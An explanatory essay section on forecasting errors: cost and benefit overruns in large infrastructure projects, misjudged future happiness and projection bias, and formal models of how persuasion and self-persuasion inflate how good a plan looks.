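Forecasts for large public projects have affected real decisions and can be checked against results. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, compared the two for 2,062 projects built in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. They used the estimates made at the time of the decision to build and adjusted costs for inflation. On average, roads cost 24% more than predicted, railways 40% more and dams 85% more. Railways had 34% fewer passengers than predicted, and rapid bus systems delivered 58% less benefit than predicted. The forecasts did not improve over time.

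Errors in cost and benefit estimates multiply. Suppose planners expect a railway to return 2 for every 1 spent. If its errors are average for a railway, its benefits are 0.66 times the forecast and its costs are 1.40 times the forecast. It then returns 2 × 0.66/1.40 = 0.94 for every 1 spent, so it loses money.

Flyvbjerg and Bester found that extra benefits failed to make up for extra costs in 80% of the 327 projects that had data on both. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) reports that projects in a sample of the same size cost 53% more than predicted on average and delivered 11% less. The economist Albert Hirschman had a more hopeful theory, that planners underestimate benefits as well as costs, so the two mistakes offset each other. This sometimes happens, as with Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than predicted but had 90% higher benefits.

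These figures could be too high or too low. Flyvbjerg and Bester measure benefits by use in the first year, which could understate the value of a railway that gains passengers slowly. But they suspect the true overruns are larger, because badly run projects are less likely to release their data.

The database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects. *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (Gardner, 2023) reports that just under half stayed within budget and about 8.5% were both on budget and on time. *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget expectations* (Flyvbjerg) puts the share that also delivered the promised benefits at 0.5%. A project that is 1% over budget counts as a failure here, so these percentages don't measure how far projects fall short.

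Average overruns also hide the rare disasters, the outcomes planners are most likely to leave out. The company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, according to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). The builders had predicted a total cost of £4.9 billion, but by 1994 the expected cost was at least £10 billion.

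For some kinds of project, past experience may not even provide a stable average. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) finds that large overruns in computing projects follow a power law, in which the probability density of an overrun of size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. The contribution of large overruns to the average is then proportional to

$$\int_{x_0}^{\infty} x \cdot x^{-\alpha}\,dx,$$

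where $x_0$ is the size at which the power law begins. This integral is infinite if $\alpha$ is 2 or less, and the estimated $\alpha$ is below 2 for part of the data. One can always calculate the average of past projects, but it never settles down, because one new disaster can change it a great deal. No real project can have an infinite cost, since someone eventually stops paying, so the infinite average belongs to the fitted curve. But a planner who considers nothing worse than the largest overrun so far may be leaving out much of the expected cost.

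### Optimism, deception or selection?

Overruns have three main explanations. Planners may honestly believe forecasts that are too favourable, they may deliberately understate costs to win approval, or the projects that get approved may tend to be those whose costs they happened to underestimate. The third is the same selection effect that produces the optimizer's curse.

Flyvbjerg argued in 2009 that honest mistakes would be spread more evenly around zero, and he and his colleagues attributed the bias to deliberate misrepresentation. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) reply that the bias doesn't imply misrepresentation. Honest mistakes may average zero over all proposed projects, but we can observe final costs only for the projects that were built.

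To see how large the selection effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 proposed Swedish road and rail projects and treated the planners' figures as the true costs and benefits. They added random errors to these figures to simulate predictions, then chose the 100 projects with the highest predicted ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than predicted on average. At 50%, the overrun was about 30%. In a larger pool where only one project in ten was approved, a standard deviation of 40% produced an overrun of almost 40%. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite a review of 21 studies in which average overruns ranged from 0 to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of a realistic size, although they had to assume how large the errors were.

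Selection could also explain why roads cost more than predicted although their benefit forecasts are fairly accurate, if cost estimates influenced approval more than benefit estimates did. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that studies disagree about whether the ratio of benefits to costs affects which projects are approved, whereas cost almost always does.

Selection can't explain the thesis students' errors, because they made their predictions when they had nearly finished and had no approval to win. Honest optimism must therefore be able to produce a large bias by itself, though this doesn't show how much it contributes to errors in predicting the cost of a dam. The study of everyday tasks is less clear, because students chose tasks they intended to finish within the week, and some probably chose tasks whose length they had underestimated.

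Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. However, forecasters' failure to learn from decades of overruns is weak evidence that they were dishonest. The CFOs learned slowly too, and they had little to gain from giving narrow ranges in a survey. Selection also continues to produce overruns however experienced the planners are, unless they correct for it. Flyvbjerg and Bester now explain the bias using behavioural science, and acknowledge that selection could create a bias in their data even if every estimate were honest.

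To tell the explanations apart, it would help to have official estimates for projects that would go ahead whatever the estimate, such as repairs required by law. It would also help to know what planners privately expected approved projects to cost, which internal documents might reveal. If only one cause were at work, we would expect the following results.

| Cost estimates | Honest optimism | Deliberate understatement | Selection |
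|---|---|---|---|
| Official, when approval doesn't depend on them | Too low | About right | About right |
| Private, for approved projects | Too low | About right | Too low |

Other tests are less useful for telling selection from deception. Selection implies larger overruns when more projects compete for the same money, but so does deception, because competition gives promoters more reason to exaggerate. Eliasson and Fosgerau propose checking whether forecasts are less inflated for projects that turn out better, as their model implies when errors are additive. Deception could produce the same pattern, since promoters of weak projects have the most reason to exaggerate.

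How far a government can rely on forecasts depends on what causes their errors. Flyvbjerg and Bester call cost-benefit analysis "worse than worthless" because it misleads the people who use it. But in Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulations, the projects with the highest predicted benefit-cost ratios were much better on average than projects chosen at random, even when the errors were large. The simulated errors were unrelated to a project's quality. If promoters exaggerate most when a project is bad, forecasts will be a worse guide to choosing projects.

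### When forecasts are accurate or too pessimistic

Some forecasts are right on average. Boutros and colleagues found that the CFOs' central forecasts of market returns were unbiased, even though the ranges they gave were far too narrow. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, benefit forecasts for bridges, buildings, power plants and roads were fairly accurate on average, though most types of project had few cases.

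Some apparent overconfidence is also reasonable. Most people rate themselves as better than average at easy tasks such as driving, and Eliasson and Fosgerau cite work by Benoît and Dubra showing that this can be rational. Suppose half of all drivers are good and have a 5% chance of an accident, while the other half are bad and have a 35% chance. Then 80% of drivers will have no accident, and each of these has a 59% chance of being a good driver, so 80% of drivers can correctly believe that they are probably in the better half.

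People can be too pessimistic about when others will finish a task. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 students, acting as observers, to predict when students in the earlier experiment would finish the computer assignment. Those students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5 on average. Even observers who saw only the students' plans, not their past performance, predicted 8.0 days.

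The students remembered typically finishing similar work 1.3 days before the deadline, but they finished this assignment nearly four days early. Anyone who relied on those memories would have expected them to finish later than they did.

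## How badly do people misjudge what they will like?

Someone can predict every fact about an outcome correctly and still misjudge how much they will like it. If a person taking a job in another city knows the salary, the rent and the length of the commute, but misjudges how much the commute will bother them after a year, their forecasting error is entirely about their own tastes.

Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings affective forecasts. According to the Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting*, people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, but they make mistakes about how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. These mistakes can change a decision, because most plans have both good and bad consequences, which people have to weigh against each other.

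### Predicted and reported happiness

In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas to predict how happy they would be in the years after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent academic post. They also asked 67 former assistant professors, who had already been granted or denied tenure, how happy they were. Everyone answered on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

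| Outcome | Years since decision | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got tenure | 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Didn't get tenure | 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Got tenure | 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Didn't get tenure | 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The forecasters expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. Among people who had been through a tenure decision, the difference was about 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The forecasts for later years were much more accurate.

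The most striking figure in the table, 4.71, is the average of only seven people's answers, which varied a lot. The true average for academics in their position could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 6.5. The forecasts and the reports also came from different people. Gilbert and colleagues point out that those who would be most miserable without tenure may work hardest to get it, so the people who fail may be the ones who mind least.

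To avoid this problem, they questioned the same people twice about the 1994 election for governor of Texas. They asked 57 voters leaving a polling station how happy they would be a month after their candidate won or lost, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, had predicted a happiness rating of 4.07 but reported 5.33, slightly above the 5.00 they had reported on election day. Supporters of George Bush, who won, had predicted 4.90 and reported 4.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

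A study of students' relationships found a similar contrast. Students who had never been through a break-up predicted that their happiness would be 3.89 two months after one. Students who had broken up within the past two months reported 5.42, about the same as the 5.27 reported by those who had never had a break-up. Some of the students who had broken up may have chosen to end the relationship, which would make the break-up less painful than the forecasters imagined. Single students, however, predicted quite accurately how happy they would be in a relationship.

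Across the three studies, people overestimated the effects of bad events much more than those of good ones. This can make an agent too cautious. Suppose an academic correctly estimates a 50% chance of getting tenure and cares only about happiness over the first five years. The predicted figures in the table give an average happiness of 4.66 for trying for tenure, so the academic would choose a safe job that gives 4.8. But the reported figures give an average of 4.98, so trying for tenure is the better choice.

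### Attention and adaptation

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible reasons for these errors. For instance, people may imagine the wrong version of an event, or start from their first reaction and adjust it too little for the passage of time. Researchers have paid most attention to two other reasons, focalism and the neglect of adaptation.

Focalism means concentrating on one event and forgetting how much else will be going on. A football fan who imagines the week after a defeat thinks about the defeat, but most of that week will be work, meals and friends. Wilson and colleagues found in 2000 that college football fans overestimated how much a result would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how often they would think about it. Fans who first considered what else would occupy their thoughts still overestimated the effect, but by less.

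People also recover from bad events partly by reinterpreting them, for example by rationalising a failure or finding fault with a lost partner. Gilbert and colleagues call these processes the psychological immune system, and the failure to anticipate them immune neglect. People don't work in the same way to reduce their good feelings, so immune neglect would explain why forecasts were less accurate for bad events than for good ones. But Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that the bad events in these studies may simply have been more extreme.

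In the election study, Richards's supporters rated Bush an average of 2.93 out of 7 as a prospective governor and expected their opinion to stay the same if he won. A month after his victory, before he had taken office, they rated him 3.60.

Gilbert and colleagues then ran laboratory experiments that made a disappointment easy or hard to explain away. In one, students received an unflattering personality assessment from either a fallible computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. The computer's verdict should be easier to recover from because students can dismiss it. Across these experiments, forecasters expected their reactions to last equally long whether or not the disappointment was easy to explain away.

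Research on illness suggests that people underestimate adaptation more generally. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) reviews a study in which healthy people predicted that quality of life on long-term kidney dialysis would be 0.39, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. The two groups might have used the scale differently, but a later experiment with more precise scales found an even larger gap. Another study followed the same patients for a year while they waited for a kidney transplant. Those who received one were less happy with their lives than they had predicted, and those who did not were happier than they had predicted.

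Asking healthy people to think harder about a disability helps separate the two explanations. If focalism were the main cause, thinking about the rest of life should raise their estimates of patients' quality of life. In experiments by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, exercises of this kind lowered the estimates, while thinking about adaptation sometimes raised them. So focalism may explain much of the error in predictions about a football match but little of the error in predictions about dialysis.

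### The projection bias model

Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this projection bias. Let $u(c,s)$ be the utility of consuming $c$ in state $s$, where the state is anything that affects tastes, such as hunger, mood or habit. Someone who is now in state $s'$ predicts the utility of consuming $c$ in a future state $s$ as

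$$\tilde{u}(c,s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s').$$

The prediction is a weighted average of utility in the future state and utility in the present one. If $\alpha$ is 0, the prediction is correct, and if $\alpha$ is 1, the person expects their tastes to stay the same.

In a 1998 experiment, Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later, either late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry, or straight after lunch. Each worker made the choice at one of these same two times. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar.

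| | Will be hungry | Will have just eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Just eaten when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Suppose 78% and 26% reflect what people really want when hungry and after lunch. Hungry workers choosing for after lunch should then have been at 26%, but they were at 42%, which is 31% of the way from 26% to their present 78%. Workers who had just eaten also leaned towards their present tastes, by 42% of the gap. If these shares vary in proportion to predicted utility, $\alpha$ is roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Office workers have been hungry thousands of times, so people evidently don't learn the full size of a change in tastes by experiencing it.

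A numerical example of the model illustrates the old advice not to shop while hungry. Suppose eating $c$ portions of food tomorrow is worth $ac - c^2/2$ dollars, where $a$ measures appetite, and each portion costs \$2. Each extra portion is worth less than the last, so the shopper buys until one more would be worth only its price, at $c = a - 2$. The shopper's appetite is 10 today and will be 4 tomorrow. With $\alpha = 1/3$, the shopper predicts an appetite of $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 10 = 6$ and buys four portions.

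| Appetite while shopping | Predicted appetite | Portions bought | Predicted value after paying | Realised value after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (same as tomorrow) | 4 | 2 | \$2.00 | \$2.00 |
| 10 (hungry) | 6 | 4 | \$8.00 | \$0 |
| 1 (just eaten) | 3 | 1 | \$0.50 | \$1.50 |

The hungry shopper expects to gain \$8 and gains nothing. Someone who shops after a large meal buys too little, but their purchase turns out better than they predicted. Projection bias can therefore make the gap positive or negative, depending on the agent's state when they choose.

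For durable goods, though, the errors don't cancel. Suppose a convertible costs 110 and is worth 100 to a buyer over its lifetime. If every day were as warm as today, it would be worth 130, and if every day were as cold as today, 70. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the buyer values the car at 112 on a warm day and 88 on a cold day, and so makes the mistake of buying it only on a warm day. If half of all days are warm, a buyer who visits the showroom once has a 50% chance of making the mistake. One who visits on ten unrelated days has a 99.9% chance, because a single warm day is enough. This is another case of the satisficer's problem, with errors caused by the weather. Loewenstein and colleagues explain that repeated opportunities to buy lead to too many purchases on average, because undoing a purchase is harder than making one later.

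Loewenstein and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence they know of fits the model. The one likely exception is noise, which people expect to get used to but tend to find more annoying over time.

### Coats, convertibles and the weather

Outside the laboratory, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders of cold-weather items in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*. They estimate that if the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F lower, the probability that the buyer returns the item rises by 3.95 percent. If this is a proportional increase, it would raise a return rate of 10% to about 10.4%.

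The effect is small, but returns are unusually good evidence of a mistake. Buying more coats in cold weather could be sensible, but a customer who returns one has changed their mind. A higher return rate therefore suggests that the cold led some people to order coats they didn't want for the rest of the winter.

*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015) used records of more than 40 million vehicle transactions. A temperature 20 degrees higher can raise sales of convertibles by just over 8% and lower sales of black vehicles by 2.1%, according to LA Weekly's *This weather making you want to … shop?*, an article on the 2012 version of the research. Clear skies reduced sales of black vehicles by 5.6% compared with overcast skies, according to *Weather matters when buying a home or car* (2012). The 2012 version also covered more than 4 million house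 sales, in which a swimming pool added \$1,600 more to the price in summer than in winter.

Car sales are weaker evidence of a mistake than returned coats. Someone who has decided to buy a convertible might wait for a sunny day to test-drive it, which would raise sales in warm weather without anyone misjudging their tastes. Busse and colleagues also name other biases that could explain the pattern, such as salience, in which the weather draws attention to a car's open roof.

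Today's weather can also distort people's estimates of probability. A person who buys a heavy coat on a freezing day may overestimate how much they will value it on a mild day (a taste error) or how many freezing days are still to come (a likelihood error). Buchheim and Kolaska discuss both explanations in a study of online advance tickets for an outdoor cinema. They chose this setting because it is especially clear to buyers that only the weather on the night of the film will matter.

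### How much of the error comes from the questions?

In most affective forecasting studies, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later, researchers ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that people understand the two questions differently. Someone who has just imagined an election defeat may take the first question to mean "How will you feel about the defeat?" If so, the researchers are comparing predicted feelings about the defeat with reported happiness in general.

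Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students who had a clear preference in the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, they asked half the students to predict how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and the other half to predict how happy they would feel about his victory. In the days after the election, they asked students how happy they felt, either in general or about his victory, assigning the question at random. They also ran a similar study of exam grades.

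Students accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the event. They overestimated only when they predicted their general happiness and later reported it without reference to the event. In separate studies, most participants misunderstood the general question in the way Levine and colleagues suspected, and clarifying it significantly reduced the overestimation.

Gilbert and colleagues had already considered a version of this objection in 1998. They replied that forecasters who forget that they won't be thinking about the event later are making a real error of prediction. Levine and colleagues accept that people make this error, called focalism, but distinguish it from misunderstanding the researcher's question. Many people in their studies gave a reasonable answer to a different question.

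Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied directly in *The impact bias is alive and well*, focusing on the meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) in Levine and colleagues' paper. They objected that it left out contrary studies, misclassified some others and averaged together conditions designed to have opposite effects. The table shows how much their changes affected the results for studies that asked about feelings towards a specific event. The figures are the average overestimation in standard deviations, so 0 means accurate forecasts and 0.5 is a moderate error.

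| When people reported their feelings about the event | Levine and colleagues | Wilson and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| After a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Each row is based on only seven studies, so a few coding decisions can change the result. Wilson and Gilbert's figure of 0.50 falls to 0.35 without the studies whose coding is disputed. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that under either coding, the error was largest when people reported their general feelings after a delay.

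The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. In one of the 1998 experiments, people read about a child's death, answered a few questions about how well written the article was, and then reported their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert thought such readers must still have the death in mind. Levine and colleagues ran a similar experiment to check. Forecasters predicted that their bad feelings would rate 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who reported their feelings immediately after reading averaged 4.33, those who first answered the filler questions averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

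So even a brief distraction makes a forecast look much less accurate. The forecast was also slightly higher than the immediate reports, by 0.29 standard deviations. Levine and colleagues treat this difference as no significant bias, but with about 90 people in each group, the true error could be from nearly zero to almost 0.6. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to their view that delay matters than to their view that immediate forecasts are accurate.

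How much the dispute matters for evaluating a plan depends on what the agent wants to know. If realised value is total happiness over time, the agent needs to predict how often a feeling will occur as well as how intense it will be. Suppose a setback lowers someone's mood by 3 points whenever they think about it. If they expect to think about it half the time but actually do so a tenth of the time, they predict an average loss of 1.5 points and experience a loss of 0.3. They overestimate the harm fivefold even though they predicted the feeling's intensity correctly.

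Later research gives some support to this division. In preliminary findings summarised on Grantome, a database of research grants, Lench and Levine report that people overestimated how often they would react emotionally and for how long. People predicted the intensity of their reactions far more accurately, though they tended to underestimate it slightly.

The review *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) describes the evidence for forecasting errors as mixed. It suggests that some of the inconsistency may arise because some researchers measure particular emotions, such as anger or excitement, while others measure how good or bad people feel overall. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* points out that most studies have concerned rare and important events. Elections remain a popular subject, as in *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S.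 Presidential Election* (2026). The size of the errors in these studies may be a poor guide to how well people can predict their enjoyment of a dinner or a day at work.

### Deciding by the toss of a coin

If people exaggerate how bad a loss will feel, we would expect them to stay too long in jobs and relationships they are thinking of leaving. Comparing people who left with people who stayed can't test this, because those who left may have had better alternatives. Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, avoided this problem by persuading people to let chance influence their decision.

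Levitt invited people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a virtual coin on his website. According to NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), a summary of the study, their decisions ranged from divorce to changing hair colour. One side of the coin meant making the change, and the other meant keeping things as they were. People didn't have to follow the result, but those who got "change" were more likely to make the change. For important decisions, this group was also happier and more satisfied with their decision six months later.

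Because the coin assigned its advice at random, the two groups should have been alike on average before the toss. Comparing them therefore gives an estimate of the effect of changing, even though some people ignored the coin. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of people told to change do so, compared with 40% of those told not to, and the first group ends up 0.3 points happier on average. The coin altered the decisions of 20% of people, so changing made those people 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 points happier on average. This assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the decision, which would be false if, for example, people enjoyed being given permission to leave, whether or not they left.

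People who are truly undecided expect both options to be equally good, so standard choice theory predicts that they will be equally happy with either if their forecasts are right on average. In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt concludes that someone who can't decide should choose the change.

The finding fits the pattern in the break-up study, but it doesn't show that the participants misjudged their feelings. They may have underestimated their chances of finding a better job, which is a likelihood error. They may also have forecast their own happiness correctly but hesitated for another reason, such as the effect of a divorce on their children. In that case, being happier after six months wouldn't prove that leaving was the better choice by their own values.

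The participants also selected themselves. They visited an economist's website, were stuck on a decision and were willing to toss a coin over it. The estimated effect applies only to those whose decision the coin changed. People who were content in their jobs, or sure enough to resign without help, never entered the study. Levitt's rule may therefore be good advice for someone who has been unable to decide for months, but the experiment is not evidence that people in general should quit more often.

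## How does persuasion make a plan look better than it is?

The errors described so far can be unintentional, but a persuader, such as a salesperson or a friend who insists that you'll love coffee, may want someone to rate a plan highly whether or not it is good. Persuasion can also raise a foresight evaluation without misleading. Suppose a job is worth 60 to an applicant who rates it at 40 because she hasn't heard about its pension. A recruiter who tells her about the pension raises her evaluation to 60, which is accurate. If he then exaggerates her chances of promotion and she rates the job at 80, she overrates it by 20 and will be disappointed.

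Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who interpret known facts for other people, and they separate these two effects. In a simplified version of the formula in their *Online Appendix*, the listener's average gain from persuasion is

$$\underbrace{(V_{\text{true}} - V_{\text{own}})}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{told}} - V_{\text{true}})}_{\text{framing}}.$$

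Each $V$ is the average realised value of the listener's choices when she interprets the facts correctly, in her own way, or as the persuader tells her to. The information part can't be negative and the framing part can't be positive, because no interpretation leads to better choices on average than the correct one. For example, a patient who can't read a scan might make choices worth 50 unaided, 80 with a correct explanation, and 70 with advice from a surgeon who is too keen to operate. With the surgeon's advice, the patient gains 30 from information and loses 10 to framing.

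### Changing the verdict without misleading the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether anyone can benefit from persuading a perfectly rational listener who knows what the persuader wants. In its main example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without more evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time.

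The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the result honestly. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. He gets more convictions from an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
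|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts all 60 defendants in the first column. She knows how the investigation works, so she knows only half are guilty. At 50% she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she then does what the prosecutor prefers. A slightly more accurate investigation would make her prefer to convict.

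The judge's average belief in guilt is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation. Honest evidence can make a rational listener more confident in some cases only by making her less confident in others. This limits what the prosecutor can achieve. Suppose the judge starts with a belief $p$ and convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least $t$. If she convicts a share $c$ of defendants, those cases alone contribute at least $ct$ to her average belief, so $ct \le p$ and

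$$c \le \frac{p}{t}.$$

Here the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A judge who insisted on 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants.

If a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the judge gives each conviction a foresight evaluation of 0.5, and half the convictions turn out to be correct. The average gap is therefore zero, even though the prosecutor has changed 60 verdicts. But the judge gains nothing, because she gets 40 acquittals and 30 convictions right, the same 70% she would have got right by acquitting everyone.

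A credulous judge who takes each "guilty" result at face value would reach the same verdicts but expect all 60 convictions to be correct. Half would be wrong, so her expectation would be too high by an average of 0.5 per conviction. The prosecutor could exploit her further by ordering a worthless test that returns "guilty" for everybody, which a rational judge would ignore. The credulous judge would convict all 100 defendants and be right only 30 times.

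In this model, the rational judge is well protected because the prosecutor can't hide or distort a result once he has it. Kamenica (2019) explains in a review that this gives the persuader more power to commit himself than he has in other models of communication. But the same outcomes can arise when the persuader may stay silent, provided that he publicly chooses how much to find out and can reveal only facts that the listener can verify. A rational listener then treats his silence as bad news. Neither version covers a salesperson who drops an unfavourable test result and whose customer never learns that he ran the test.

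The prosecutor and judge also start with the same correct belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, extends the model to people who start with different beliefs. Suppose the judge thinks 40% of defendants are guilty when the true figure is 30%. She still acquits everyone if she hears no evidence. But the prosecutor can now use a test that gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and two-thirds of innocent ones, because out of 100 defendants she expects it to pick out 40 guilty people and 40 innocent ones. It actually picks out 30 guilty people and about 47 innocent ones, so only 39% of her convictions are correct, when she expected half to be. Although she understands the test perfectly, her verdicts are right 53% of the time, compared with 70% if she had ignored the test and acquitted everyone.

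### Stories that fit the known facts

A persuader can change a listener's mind without new evidence by changing how she interprets the evidence she already has. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example, an investor is deciding whether to fund an entrepreneur's sixth company. The first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. In this example, the entrepreneur's true chance of success has never changed, so the investor should put the chance of another success at (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%.

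The entrepreneur has a different story, in which he learned from his early failures and only the last three companies count. This raises the estimate to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. The false story also fits the record better. If $\theta$ is the chance of success, the probability of getting exactly this record is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\theta^3\,d\theta = \frac{1}{60}$$

under the true story, and

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,d\theta \times \int_0^1 \theta^3\,d\theta = \frac{1}{12}$$

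under the false one. An investor who believes whichever story makes the facts more probable will therefore choose the false story by a factor of five, even if someone else tells her the true one.

Her mistake is to ignore that the entrepreneur chose his story after seeing the record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare this to data mining, in which a researcher tries many hypotheses on the same data and reports the one that works. The entrepreneur could have placed the turning point after any of the first four companies. Averaged over these four possibilities, the record is only 2.3 times as probable with a change as without one. Suppose the investor thought beforehand that one entrepreneur in ten undergoes such a change, with all four points equally likely. She should then raise her estimate from 57% to about 61%, not to 80%.

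The need to fit the facts restrains a persuader somewhat. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, a broker wants a client, Pat, to buy an investment fund that did well last year. Pat believes that 20% of funds are good, that 75% of good funds have high returns in a given year, and that 25% of bad funds do too. On these beliefs, a fund has a 35% chance of high returns (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25), and a fund with high returns has a 43% chance of being good. Pat will invest only if that chance is at least 50%.

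The broker could claim that only good funds ever have high returns, but then the fund's success would have had only a 20% chance. That fits the facts worse than Pat's own view does, so Pat rejects the claim as too good to be true. The broker does better by exaggerating less and claiming that all good funds get high returns, along with just under 19% of bad ones. This story fits the facts as well as Pat's own view and raises the chance that the fund is good to 0.20/0.35, or 57%, so Pat invests.

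Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that longer records don't necessarily protect listeners from being misled, because they give a persuader more places to claim a turning point. Competition between persuaders favours stories that make the known facts unsurprising, and such stories leave people's beliefs close to where they started. This makes people harder to mislead but also harder to inform. These results assume that listeners can't think of alternative stories and don't allow for a persuader's freedom to choose among them.

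A persuader can also tell someone what she will enjoy, as the friend does in the coffee example. She may have no past reactions of her own to compare with the promise, but she can test coffee with one sip. Free trials, which Kamenica and Gentzkow also discuss as an application of their model, let a seller offer this kind of test before the purchase. The danger is greater when the buyer has to pay first or wait years for the benefit. Witnesses at American hearings on doorstep selling in 1971 described a salesman who promised a widow with three children that an encyclopedia would be their "ticket to college".

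### Keeping the argument that works

Choosing the most effective of many arguments resembles choosing the highest of many noisy estimates. Suppose a travel agent knows ten ways to present a holiday that is really worth 50 to a customer. Her estimate of its value after each presentation would have an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. If the agent picks a presentation at random, her estimate is right on average. If he has learned from similar customers which presentation will raise her estimate most, and uses it, she overvalues the holiday by about 15 on average, the same amount as in the optimizer's curse with ten options.

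The customer is in a worse position than someone choosing between ten plans, who sees all ten estimates and can shrink each one. She sees only the presentation the travel agent chose. Suppose she knows that holidays like this one have an average value of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If he had picked the presentation at random, she would be right to halve the distance between her estimate and 50. But he didn't, so halving it still leaves her at about 58, which is 8 too high. To correct the remaining error, she would need to know how many presentations he could have used.

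Persuasion can make a plan look better than it is even when no one deliberately chooses the arguments. For example, training a chatbot on its users' immediate ratings can favour whatever raises those ratings.

### Persuading oneself

People can also persuade themselves. Motivated reasoning is psychologists' term for thinking that favours the conclusion a person wants to reach. One simple way to do this is to stop looking for evidence once it supports that conclusion. Suppose half of all reviews of a camera are favourable, and someone who wants to buy it reads up to nine, stopping as soon as favourable reviews outnumber the rest. That person has a 75% chance of ending with a favourable majority, compared with 50% for someone who always reads all nine. Self-persuasion works only on people who ignore or forget how they selected the evidence. A buyer who kept the stopping rule in mind could allow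 for it, just as the rational judge allows for the prosecutor's choice of tests.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether wanting a conclusion changes how people read evidence. Pairs of participants played the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident. They all read the same case file, predicted what a judge would award and tried to agree on a settlement. Some learned which side they were on before reading the file and others only afterwards. The predictions were much further apart in pairs who knew their sides first, and 28% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Both groups had the same interests by the time they negotiated, so the difference must have come from how they had read the file.

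Debating competitions provide a test outside the laboratory, because organisers assign speakers to sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found in *Self-Persuasion* that debaters' beliefs about relevant facts moved towards the side they had to argue, and that they became overconfident in the strength of that side's case. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters heard the other side's arguments and when they were paid ten times as much for accurate answers. A salesperson may likewise persuade himself that a bad product is good before he persuades customers, so his sincerity is poor evidence of the product's quality.

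### Changed minds and later regret

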